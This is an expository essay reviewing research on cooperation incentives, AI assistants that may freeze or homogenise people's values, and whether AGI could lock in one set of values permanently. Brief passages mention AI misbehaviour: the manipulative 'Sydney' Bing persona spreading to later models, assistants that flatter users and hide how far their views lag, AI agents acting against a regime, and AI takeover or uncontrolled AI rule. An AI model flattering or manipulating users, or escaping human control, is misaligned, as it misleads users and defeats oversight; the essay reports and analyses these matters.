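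People might go on cooperating out of habit or loyalty where a simple program would stop. In *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate* (2020), Lefebvre and Stenger tested this with 200 people in Strasbourg. Groups of four played 30 rounds of a common-fund game, and each player received 20 tokens per round. In some groups, members could fine or reward one another during the first 15 rounds and knew that this would then end.

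| Average contribution | Rounds 11–15 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentives at any time | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Fines until round 15 | 14.3 | 10.7 | 7.4 |
| Money rewards until round 15 | 13.6 | 9.8 | 4.7 |

People kept some of the habit, but it was fading. By the last five rounds, groups that had used money rewards no longer gave significantly more than groups that had never had incentives. Lefebvre and Stenger conclude that rewards have more persistent effects than sanctions, partly because people who had received large rewards went on to contribute more, but the averages for money rewards and fines don't obviously support this conclusion. The effects of gentler methods may fade even while the methods are in use. In a common-pool experiment by Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), *From self-interest to collective action*, a default that suggested taking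 little reduced what people took only for a while, and its effect faded faster than that of a default that suggested taking a lot.

For moral development, it matters more whether good behaviour spreads to situations that no rule covers. *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences and Beliefs* (2017) reports an experiment in which groups played two identical common-fund games, and some groups had an institution that enforced contributions in one of them. These groups generally gave more in the other game too. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, they also gave more in later one-off games without enforcement. The World Economic Forum's *How can we create a culture of cooperation?* (2015) similarly reports that people who had played games that rewarded altruism later sacrificed more for strangers, especially if they tended to rely on intuition.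 Aristotle expected good laws to have this effect. But the new situations in these experiments came soon after the old ones and closely resembled them. Lefebvre and Stenger cite another experiment in which the effects lasted within the same game but didn't carry over significantly to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

AI could also take part as a member of the group. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people in a common-fund game with a bot, which they labelled either human or AI. The bot always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's average. After ten rounds, each person played a single Prisoner's Dilemma, supposedly with someone from the same group. The researchers found no sign among the 236 participants that cooperative norms carried over less from groups with a member labelled AI, although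 they had expected this. People who had contributed more, or whose groups had, were more likely to cooperate afterwards, whichever label the bot had.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds that AI can help establish norms, because generous people would cooperate in both games whatever they learned in the first. Players saw only the group's total, and the bot's strategy made no significant difference to what they gave, so there is little sign that they learned anything from a bot that contributed everything. The researchers showed that the label changed contributions by less than 5 tokens out of 100, but they ran no such test on the later game, so they could have missed a modest difference there. They also note that another team found less cooperation when people believed that all their partners were machines.

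### When payments weaken moral motives

Incentives can also weaken the motives people already have, which psychologists and economists call crowding out. Someone who collects for charity out of kindness may start to see it as a badly paid job once they are offered a small fee. *Self-Reported Voluntary Blame-Taking* cites an experiment in which people who received small payments collected less for charity than people who received nothing, and people who received large payments collected no more than those who received nothing. It also cites evidence that money encourages good deeds done in private but not those done in public. One plausible reason is that a public good deed impresses people less when the person doing it is paid.

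However, two meta-analyses cited in *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* found that both rewards and punishments can increase cooperation. In *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, even fines too small to make cooperating profitable led people to cooperate more, and the researchers suggest that fines may work by making people see that not cooperating is wrong. After the incentives ended, the Strasbourg groups also kept giving at least as much as groups that had never had incentives. If the incentives had destroyed people's willingness to contribute, those groups should have given less.

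These results may be compatible. Players in a laboratory common-fund game give little by the end, so incentives have few moral motives to crowd out, whereas charity collectors start with a good reason to work for nothing. If that is the explanation, payments are riskiest where people already do right willingly. A subsidy may do no moral harm to farmers who only want to produce eggs cheaply, but it could lead a farmer who gave up cages out of pity to think of hens as a source of grants.

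### From a game to a country

A planner for a country would also have to cope with people who adapt to it. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out that training a planner on simulated players who imitate people is circular, because it requires a good model of how people behave under the planner's rule before anyone has lived under it. Researchers can alternate between collecting data and retraining, and in the investment game about seven cycles were enough to beat rules that people had designed. Each of those cycles needed only a short online game, while a single cycle for a cage ban might take ten years.

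People can also behave strategically. In a simulated economy that Tacchetti and colleagues describe, the artificial workers learned to shift income between tax years. The planner set tax rates above 50% for everyone and up to 80% for people on lower incomes, which no electorate is likely to accept. People who know that a planner is learning from them could also misbehave on purpose to get a better rule. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues more generally that incentives lose their effect as people adapt, so institutions must keep changing to keep working.

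An intervention can improve results on average but make them much worse in some situations. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested five interventions on six language models across 1,535 games. All five improved the overall results, and a mediator helped most. But in games of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, contracts raised the rate of crashes from 6% to 38%. Models that expected the other driver to swerve often drove straight. A planner can also achieve the wrong goal. In the model in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), heavy punishment can keep cooperation high, but the losses from punishing can cancel most or all of the benefit to people.

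In all the games with people, the researchers fixed the payoffs and chose the planner's goal. Players could at most vote between two rules. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a limited version of democracy because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership, and they say that AI-designed rules are not ready for real-world use. Outside a game, egg farmers could lobby for a looser definition of a cage, help elect a government that shuts the program down, or persuade voters that cheap food matters more than hens. A planner trained only to keep farmers cooperating would have no way to distinguish a campaign to dodge the rule from a fair objection to it.

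## How AI assistants could freeze or flatten values unintentionally

AI assistants could change a country's values even if the companies that make them want only a helpful product and, unlike campaigners for a cage ban, aren't seeking a particular change. Developers train assistants on what people write and which answers they prefer. People take advice from the assistants, and some of it affects what they think and write next. Developers then train new assistants on the resulting writing and preferences.

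This loop could freeze values, so that people keep opinions they would otherwise have revised. It could also flatten them, so that people's opinions become more alike. Either can happen without the other. If every family's assistant preserved that family's 2026 views on animals, the country's views would be frozen but as divided as before.

### An assistant that lags behind its user

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of freezing. Everyone in it has a personal assistant that learns its user's values from their history together. The model has six main quantities:

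| Symbol | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| V | The user's values | |
| M | The assistant's picture of those values | |
| E | The values that would serve the user best in present conditions | |
| α | Influence strength: how far the assistant pulls the user towards its picture, as a share of the gap, in each step | 0.1 |
| λ | Assistant learning rate: how far the assistant updates its picture towards the user, as a share of the same gap | 0.1 |
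| w | Human learning rate: how far experience moves the user towards E, as a share of that gap | 0.05 |

Leaving out friends and random changes of mind, the two kinds of change in each step are

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

A shopper who has never minded that hens are kept in cages might begin to mind as she learns more about them. If her assistant infers her views by averaging over their past conversations, it will still talk about food as if she didn't care, and each conversation will pull her slightly back towards her earlier indifference.

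Now suppose that E moves at a steady speed v. After a while, the user and the assistant's picture both move at that speed too, each some distance behind. The picture moves at speed v only if it trails the user by v/λ. That gap pulls the user back by αv/λ in every step. Experience therefore has to move her forward by v and also make up for the pull, so w × lag = v + αv/λ. Rearranged, this gives

lag = (α + λ) / (λw) × v

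With a speed of 0.002 per step, on scales that run from −1 to 1, and w at 0.05, the formula gives these results:

| α | λ | User's lag behind E | Lag in steps | Gap between user and assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 120 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.048 | 24 | 0.004 |

People lag even without an assistant, because learning takes time. An assistant with strong influence makes the lag six times as long, but one that updates its picture quickly adds little to the lag.

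The last column shows why users may not notice. The gap between user and assistant is v/λ, which doesn't contain α, so a shopper who compares the assistant's picture with her own values finds an equally close match whether she is 20 steps behind or 120. In the model, people decide whether to use an assistant by that comparison alone. They use it with probability e^(−5 × gap²), which is 99.8% in each of the first three rows. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and add that an assistant that flatters its user makes the trap harder to escape by hiding any gap that exists.

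Nobody has measured α in real life. The persuasion experiments instead measured a push towards a position that researchers had chosen, and most of those effects faded within months. An assistant in daily use constantly renews its pull, so fading offers less protection here. But the pull could be much weaker than the default. If α were 0.01, the lag would be 0.044, only a tenth longer than with no assistant.

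### After a sudden change

Conditions can also change suddenly, as they might if a disease spread from crowded henhouses to people. Tomašev and colleagues simulated a sudden change by moving E a long way in a single step and following the population for another 120 steps. People soon caught up when α was 0.1, but when it was 0.5 they stayed far from the new best values while continuing to use their assistants heavily. In further simulations, recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

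The paper describes the second population as trapped, but the equations for a single user imply a long delay, which would not be enough to make values permanent on purpose. If conditions stay still after the jump and the other rates keep their default values, 37% of the original gap remains after 120 steps with α at 0.5, compared with 6% with α at 0.1. The remaining gap then halves about every 89 steps in the first case and every 32 in the second. The seriousness of the delay depends on the length of a step, which the model does not specify. If a step is a week, 89 steps is less than two years, but if it is a year, most people would die before they caught up.

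The delay can feed on itself if institutions follow public opinion. In an extension of the model, E moves partly because of outside forces, such as new technology, and partly towards the population's average values. Slow people then hold back their institutions, and slow institutions give people less to catch up with. The steady speed of change becomes

outside speed / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

where κ is the rate at which institutions respond to people. If κ is 0.05 and the other rates keep their defaults, society changes at half the outside speed when α is 0, a third when α is 0.1 and a seventh when α is 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. On this account, an animal program could face a parliament that waits for voters whose assistants keep reminding them of what they used to think.

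### How subcultures disappear

The same paper also warns of flattening. Suppose the values that work best in a fishing village lie at +1 on some scale and those that work best in a city lie at −1. If the two populations influence each other strongly enough, both end up near 0, which suits neither. Even if there is only one person from each place, and each influences the other no more strongly than experience does, they settle at +⅓ and −⅓.

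A dense social network would flatten values in the village and the city just as much if nobody in either had an assistant. When conditions stay constant, each assistant's picture of its user eventually becomes accurate, so M − V falls to zero and α drops out of the equations.

Some developers train their AI models to follow a constitution, a written set of principles for how the model should behave. In another extension of their model of subcultures, Tomašev and colleagues add a pull from every AI assistant towards one such set of values. Subcultures then become less distinct, even if their members have little contact with one another. A personal assistant that follows its user's history would tend to preserve differences between people, while a constitution shared by hundreds of millions of users would tend to shrink them. Today's products combine the two, and the subculture model can't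 show which effect is larger without measurements of both pulls.

### Who decides which values fit the times

The proposed remedy for freezing is an adaptive assistant, whose influence weakens when the user is far from E and returns to normal once she has caught up. In a simulated jump with α at 0.8, a fixed assistant held its user near her old values, while an adaptive one let her move. λ also has to rise, because an assistant whose picture is still out of date pulls her back once its influence returns. Tomašev and colleagues caution that such rapid updating could make values swing back and forth.

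To do any of this, an assistant would need to measure how far its user's values are from those that suit the times. The researchers concede that a real system would have to rely on a proxy. Natural candidates are how satisfied people are and how well they get on with others, but both partly measure how well a person fits in. An abolitionist in an eighteenth-century slave port would have scored badly. An adaptive assistant would have responded by weakening his attachment to his earlier convictions, leaving his neighbours to influence him.

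A more serious problem is that the model assumes there is a single best set of values, and that a person's success falls steadily as their values get further from it. Real conditions may reward several different sets of values equally, and people can disagree about what counts as success, as the founders and heirs of the animal program do. Conditions can also reward bad values. For example, where caged eggs are cheap and everyone else buys them, a person who doesn't mind cages has an easier life.

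Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They don't claim that fitting in is ethically right, and they list as a notable limitation that the model doesn't distinguish helpful change from harmful change. If human rights protections were eroding, attachment to older values might be a safeguard. Under the lag formula with α at 0.5, people would be 120 steps late in turning against human rights, just as they would be in turning against cages. A low α is therefore desirable only if change is usually for the better, which is roughly what Sauer believes and Hanson doubts. The simulated population also has no births or deaths, so the results apply within a generation and can't cover all of a fifty-year program.

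### Hearing one's own opinion back

A personal assistant learns from one user, but the companies that train large models learn from all their users at once. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this larger feedback loop between users and models can leave a population confident in a false belief.

In a thought experiment, a hundred people are trying to estimate how many caged hens break a bone. Each keeps making rough observations, and with enough of these anyone could work out the answer. Each person also reports their estimate to an AI, which combines the reports and announces the result. People treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it includes what they told the AI earlier. They therefore count their own opinions twice, become more confident, and report the more confident estimates to the AI, which includes them in its next announcement.

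Whether this does lasting damage depends on n × a × b, where n is the number of people, a is how far the AI trusts each of them, and b is how far each of them trusts the AI. A trust of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. With 100 people and both kinds of trust at 0.1, the product is 1. Every round trip through the AI multiplies the weight of old evidence by this product. After fifty round trips, a piece of evidence has half a percent of its original weight if the product is 0.9, but 117 times its original weight if the product is 1.1. New observations arrive at a steady rate, so when the product is above 1, the early observations come to outweigh them, and the chance errors in those early observations become the group's settled belief.

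The result for a trust of 0.1 depends on the AI giving each person the same weight however many people there are. Qiu and colleagues note that trust tends to fall as a group grows. If the AI gave each of n people only 1/n of full trust, the product would equal b. Lock-in would then require people to treat the AI's announcements as more reliable than the AI reported them to be. The model also leaves out conversations between people and any knowledge the AI gets from elsewhere.

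The researchers then simulated the loop with language models. A hundred copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, started with opinions from a Reddit forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that could see all their opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of views. But the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, and the copies may not change their minds as people do. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people in Britain who had read Reddit comments on three topics. All six models gave too many neutral opinions, and they changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts.

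Evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a separate website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in people's messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. Diversity is high if two concepts picked at random tend to sit far apart. The main tests used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion:

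| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did diversity fall over the year? | It fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Did the trend turn downwards when a new version of a model arrived? | Yes, at all three updates, though at one of them four of the five other measures showed no clear fall |
| Did updates reduce diversity for individual heavy users? | All six measures pointed that way, but only two of the results were statistically significant |

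The second row is the most interesting, because a gradual shift in who uses chatbots would not normally change the trend on the day of an update. It still doesn't establish the loop. A new version might attract different questions because it has different strengths, and what people type into a chatbot only loosely reflects what they believe. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and suggest that AI companies run better tests, since they could assign users to different versions at random.

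### Losses that people might not recognise

The trust trap hides a lag because the user and assistant fall behind together. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) argues that a whole culture could have the same blind spot, because people judge changes in their culture by values that the culture gave them. A slow change in someone's idea of a good life can be harder to notice than the loss of a job, because they may feel only that they now want different things.

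Sahoo defines memetic capture as a process in which AI gradually displaces people from producing, selecting, passing on and contesting ideas, until cultural change no longer mainly serves them and they can no longer recognise what has happened. AI can take over making stories and images and choosing what people see. It can also replace the friends, mentors and opponents with whom people work out their values. Sahoo considers this last change the most profound, because conversation with other people ties a culture to human experience.

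The paper's example of the loop is "Sydney", a volatile and manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users sought it out, journalists wrote about it, and their articles could become training data for later models. Researchers then found that they could easily prompt other companies' models into similar behaviour. The episode shows AI systems picking up a pattern from published text without anyone planning it, though people easily recognised the pattern as strange.

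Sahoo offers no new data, and the theory is hard to test because it claims that people can't recognise capture. It implies that capture hasn't happened yet if people object to AI's influence, but a lack of objections might be a symptom of capture. Sahoo also relies on social media as a precedent, stating that recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections. Qiu and colleagues report that systematic reviews have not reached a definite conclusion on whether such algorithms create echo chambers.

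The proposed remedy is easier to test than the theory. Sahoo would have regulators track the share of popular culture made by people, the share of curation decisions overseen by people, the time people spend talking with one another rather than with AI, and the variety of AI output compared with human work. Citizens' assemblies, with seats reserved for minority cultures, would set binding rules before companies released new kinds of product. Acting early is meant to avoid the blind spot. But a community might freely choose more AI in its cultural life, and Sahoo admits to having no clean answer to that.

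### Whether people are becoming more alike

Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike* reports on a March 2026 opinion paper by researchers at the University of Southern California, who argue that chatbots are standardising how people speak, write and think. That would be a serious loss if societies learn morally from disagreement. The claim requires that models write alike, that people who use them write alike, and that those people then come to think alike, and the evidence is weaker for each step than for the one before.

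Models tend to make the same arguments. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short essays from New York Times debates with essays by five leading models on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, for example, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and dropping the anxiety. When the researchers asked for varied answers, a typical model produced about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. The arguments most likely to be missing were those that only one person had made, which are the kind a moral reformer would be likely to make. Ordinary people might have been less varied than these writers, whom newspaper editors had invited, presumably in part because they disagreed. The study also found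 that automatic evaluators designed to predict human preferences favoured common arguments, so models' arguments could become even more alike if developers train on such ratings.

Some reports have overstated how uniform AI answers are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a well-known study in which dozens of models wrote metaphors about time and supposedly produced just two groups of answers. In a new set of 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, but many other metaphors appeared. The original study had no human answers for comparison, and its threshold for similarity was so low that 20% to 32% of answers expressing different ideas counted as similar. Some excess similarity remained after Schaeffer and colleagues corrected for this.

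When people write with a model's help, the result can drift from what they meant. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a model. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. But people chose how much to use the model, and those without a firm opinion may have let it do more of the writing.

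A second test avoids that problem. The researchers had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021, using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students' revisions were small and went in many directions, while the models' were large and all went in roughly the same direction. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, a model could change an argument. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars, and the model added "until we can implement them efficiently".

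Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from an analysis of more than 880,000 texts. Rewriting by models cut the variation in the complexity of people's writing by 21% to 50%, but 87% of the rewrites scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning. Such scores are hard to interpret on their own. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) found that randomly paired Reddit comments had an average similarity of 0.92 on one common measure and 0.11 on another.

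Small edits could add up if people read one another's edited posts. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve or draft posts on 13 disputed topics while preserving their meaning. Models from different companies biased the posts in largely similar directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The researchers then modelled a network in which people mix their original opinion with what they read, and found that the network can amplify the bias.

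Suppose everyone starts at 50 on a 100-point scale, and each edit moves a post a tenth of the way towards 80. A single edit turns 50 into 53. If people give their original opinion a weight of 20% and their friends' posts 80%, they eventually settle at 58.6, almost three times the shift from a single edit. If they instead give their original opinion 80% and their friends' posts 20%, they settle at 50.7, which is a smaller shift than a single edit produces. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how stubborn people are. Most political persuasion fades quickly, which suggests that many people are fairly stubborn.

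*Doom Researching* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies that found a small but statistically significant loss of variety in ideas among people who used AI, with a larger loss in tightly constrained tasks than in open-ended ones. Studies that measured values found less narrowing. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, people's values shifted temporarily towards personal concerns but did not become detectably more alike.

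The largest test on public discussion found no flattening. Liu and Shu re-examined an earlier study by Liu, in which conservatives on a Reddit forum seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The study had turned each comment into a list of numbers and averaged the similarity between pairs. On that measure, longer comments look more alike whatever their topic, and the conservatives' comments had been getting shorter until 2022, then stopped shrinking. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of the same length, 81% of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals remained. They then compared only comments of similar length, using a set of 6.06 million, and found no break in the trend after ChatGPT's release. The two camps had grown more alike between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

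The same error appeared in an analysis of 575,000 answers on eight question-and-answer sites. Answers on two technical sites seemed to become more uniform after ChatGPT, but people there had only started writing longer ones. A well-known experiment on short stories held up, and writers who received an AI idea did produce more similar stories than those who did not. The WildChat study used a different kind of measure, so this error doesn't necessarily affect it.

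These results fit together if AI narrows what people write while they are using it but has not yet changed public discussion much. Liu and Shu couldn't tell which comments came from people who used AI, and their data from the question-and-answer sites end in March 2024, so they could have missed a small or recent effect. AI use has grown since then, and how people use it may matter as much as how many do. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found that people with more experience of AI stuck more closely to its suggestions, which made their work less varied.

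An assistant's design can also affect how varied people's ideas are. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people who worked with a model that asked them questions ended up with more varied ideas than they started with. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that a model's product ideas became much more varied when people chose the problems and the model supplied only the solutions. A school assistant that asks pupils what they think a hen's life is like may therefore leave a class with more opinions than before, while one that drafts their essays could leave it with fewer.

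## Whether advanced AI could make one set of values permanent

An assistant that keeps reminding people of their old views might delay a country's change of mind about hens by years. Making the founders' view permanent would be far harder, because that view would have to survive every future election, war, discovery and generation of children. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has about a 50% chance of surviving 69 years. The yearly risk would have to be no higher than about one in 1.4 million for the regime to have the same chance of lasting a million years.

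No regime or creed has come close to making its values permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make this possible. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. One reason they give is that AGI could remove the causes that have ended or changed past regimes.

### Why regimes and creeds have always changed

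Dictatorships usually survive the death of the dictator. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) examines all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to *When dictators die, stability reigns*, a news report on their work, the regime was still in place through the following year in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when a leader left in some other way. Good Authority, a political science site, reports coups in 6% of cases after a death in office and 32% after other exits. The comparison exaggerates the effect of a death in office, because the other exits include coups, civil wars and invasions, when the regime was already in trouble. Guinea is one exception to the pattern. When Sékou Touré died in 1984, the army seized power before the ruling party could settle the succession.

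A regime can also outlive its founder without keeping his values. China's Communist Party survived Mao's death in 1976, but within a few years it let families farm for profit. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite an estimate that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. Ending death might therefore do much to preserve a regime's values, even if it did little to help the regime survive.

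Revolts are a bigger danger to regimes, especially when soldiers or police join in or stand aside. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability in a Model for the Collapse of Historical States* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) models factions that choose between accepting their position and rebelling at some loss to themselves. In the model, a little discontent is harmless until political inequality has built up, and then it can bring the state down suddenly. The model's states are least stable when their leaders are most powerful. Lawson and Oak lacked precise data to test this, but *Cliophysics* found that in some countries the risk of political change is high at first, falls, and rises again as the system ages. A revolt doesn't necessarily bring freedom. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz) reports that about half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another.

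Outsiders have ended many of the rest. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, and the Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century. In a simulation of Old World states, *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* found that 30% collapsed from within and growing neighbours annexed the others. The largest simulated empires had few rivals able to invade them, but all eventually collapsed from within. If the model is right, a world government with no outside enemies would still have to solve its internal problems.

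Creeds also change because circumstances do. Farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Even without new technology, children don't copy their parents' values exactly. Texts also don't cover questions their writers never considered. The Bible, for example, doesn't mention embryo research, and nobody can ask its writers about it.

### A constitution that enforces itself

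Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that could store a whole mind rather than just a text. The mind would have discussed hundreds of difficult cases with the founders, and the institution could consult it whenever a new case came up. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution.

Digital records can last because an error in one copy can be corrected from the others. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of getting a particular digit wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that a majority of copies is wrong is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five. A meteor could destroy every copy in a building at once, so the institution would keep copies in many places and replace any it lost.

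Even if error correction keeps the hardware from ever making a mistake, an AI system has to learn about the world to act in it, and what it learns might change its values. The proposed remedy is to restart systems often from a version that the institution has tested thoroughly. To judge a difficult case, the institution could start several fresh copies of that version, give each the arguments in a different order, and see whether they agree. Copies that have learned little would supervise those that have learned a lot. If an argument kept unsettling the copies, the institution could stop anyone from pursuing it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that even incoherent values could survive if the institution prevented philosophical progress.

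All this assumes that developers can give an AI system the intended goals, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires only an easier version of the task. The systems wouldn't have to be more intelligent than people, and an institution that had banned competing AI could use slow and expensive methods. A rough match to the founders' values might also be enough, since the founders' alternative is to trust every future generation.

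The institution would then have to defend itself. AGI could do the work of soldiers, police and power-station staff, so nobody could bring the institution down by refusing to work. At the extreme, it could assign an AI system to watch every person. In 2022, renting roughly enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year to watch one person around the clock. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and ten years at that rate would reduce the annual cost to between $292 and $14,600. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary, since it might be enough to stop people from building powerful weapons or founding a rival society in space.

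The argument mixes technical premises with political ones, and the political ones have less support:

| Premise | Kind | Support in *AGI and Lock-in* |
|---|---|---|
| Computers can store detailed values without error | Technical | Strong |
| Developers can give AI systems those values | Technical | Unsolved, but probably solvable with enough time and effort |
| The systems will keep those values as they learn | Technical | More likely than not, though some sources of drift may be unknown |
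| Someone powerful will want to make the values permanent | Political | A brief discussion, including past rulers who wanted lasting influence |
| One institution will dominate the world, perhaps because the main powers agree to create it | Political | An assumption |
| A dominant institution with loyal AI can stop any rebellion | Mostly technical | Strong, apart from some doubt about hacking |

Finnveden and colleagues claim that such an institution is feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to build one. They are most confident that one could last for millions of years on Earth, since a society could do so by giving up growth and new technology altogether.

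### Why extinction may not be the only lasting event

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) makes a claim about likelihood. It responds to the view that the effects of anything done today, except human extinction, will disappear over millions of years.

MacAskill replies that extinction might not leave the world empty. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, it stays empty in only a quarter of cases. So preventing extinction mostly affects who lives here, and whether that is good depends on whether humans would do better than their replacements. The same is true of preventing an AI takeover, since the AI would probably build its own civilisation.

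The percentages are guesses, but the argument doesn't depend much on them. Anyone who calls an AI takeover bad for the distant future has already judged one civilisation better than another. So they can't call it hopeless speculation to ask whether American or Chinese dominance would be better.

MacAskill lists several events that could happen this century and have lasting effects, including the creation of institutions that AGI enforces, the end of ageing, and the copying of minds. If Stalin could have made digital copies of himself, he could have filled the Politburo and the army with them. People may also learn to design their successors, including their own children. A dictator who could design citizens to sincerely approve of the regime wouldn't need to spy on them. Democracies could also make the mistake of giving every child the moral views of the day. If moral progress depends partly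 on new generations seeing things afresh, this might stop it.

People might also rewrite their own minds. A religious zealot could choose to be certain of their faith whatever the evidence. Settling space could have lasting effects even if no one wanted permanence, because whoever claims star systems first may keep them if they are easy to defend.

A regime wouldn't need all these powers at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that secures itself for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 10% risk of falling in each period, it has a 17% chance of surviving 17 periods, which cover 1.3 million years. If it instead halves the risk each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its chance of never falling is 81%.

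These calculations show how a short hold on power could become a very long one, but they assume that the regime keeps getting better at surviving. *Cliophysics* found that some political systems become more likely to end as they age, which is a reason to doubt that assumption, at least while people run the regime.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or AI takeover. He gives no calculation for this figure. He has stronger evidence that people would try to entrench their values, because rulers have often wanted to make theirs permanent. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. Until now, the next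 ruler could usually undo such work, as in sixteenth-century England, where Mary I burned Protestants and made everyone attend Catholic Mass, and Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass a few years later.

### Organisations that survive but change

Hanson doubts that AGI would end this pattern. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations can already outlive their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age, but it "rots", becoming harder to use and maintain as the systems around it change.

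Organisations don't necessarily weaken with age. *The mortality of companies* cites evidence from Italy, Spain and France that the lifespans of firms roughly follow an exponential distribution, so an old firm is about as likely to fail next year as a young one. But a constant risk still rules out permanence unless it is tiny.

Finnveden and colleagues can reply that human organisations depend on people, who have desires of their own and can't be restored to an earlier state. That answers Hanson's point about firms and nations better than his point about software. An AI judge restored from a copy saved in 2050 to settle a case in 2550 would have missed five centuries. It could learn about them and risk changing its values, or the institution could keep the world so simple that there was little to learn. Keeping values fixed might therefore require stagnation, which a ruler without rivals could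 accept but a country in an arms race could not.

### Rivals, rebels and new ideas

Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that the argument relies on something close to world peace, because most of the great powers would have to agree on a single institution. He considers this hope utopian in a world under growing stress from climate change.

Lasting stability could also come about without peaceful agreement. MacAskill thinks that if AI rapidly improved itself, a small lead could give one country or alliance decisive power. If defence became much easier than attack, rivals could also coexist indefinitely, each with its own fixed values. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that AI could enforce agreements between states even if both sides came to regret them. Competition therefore doesn't guarantee change, but nobody knows which of these situations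 would arise.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) expects AI to make authoritarian states less secure. Automation would leave a regime with many unemployed and angry citizens. The regime also couldn't jail or frighten an AI agent, which can move across borders and might work against it. That possibility contradicts the premise that AI can be reliably loyal. If the premise is false, Finnveden and colleagues' scheme fails, but they expect the more likely result to be rule by AI systems that nobody controls, which wouldn't help the citizens.

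Rulers can start entrenching themselves before AGI exists. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems across different kinds of regime and found that the systems that help authoritarian control aren't necessarily advanced or accurate. Combining large sets of personal data and weakening oversight can be enough.

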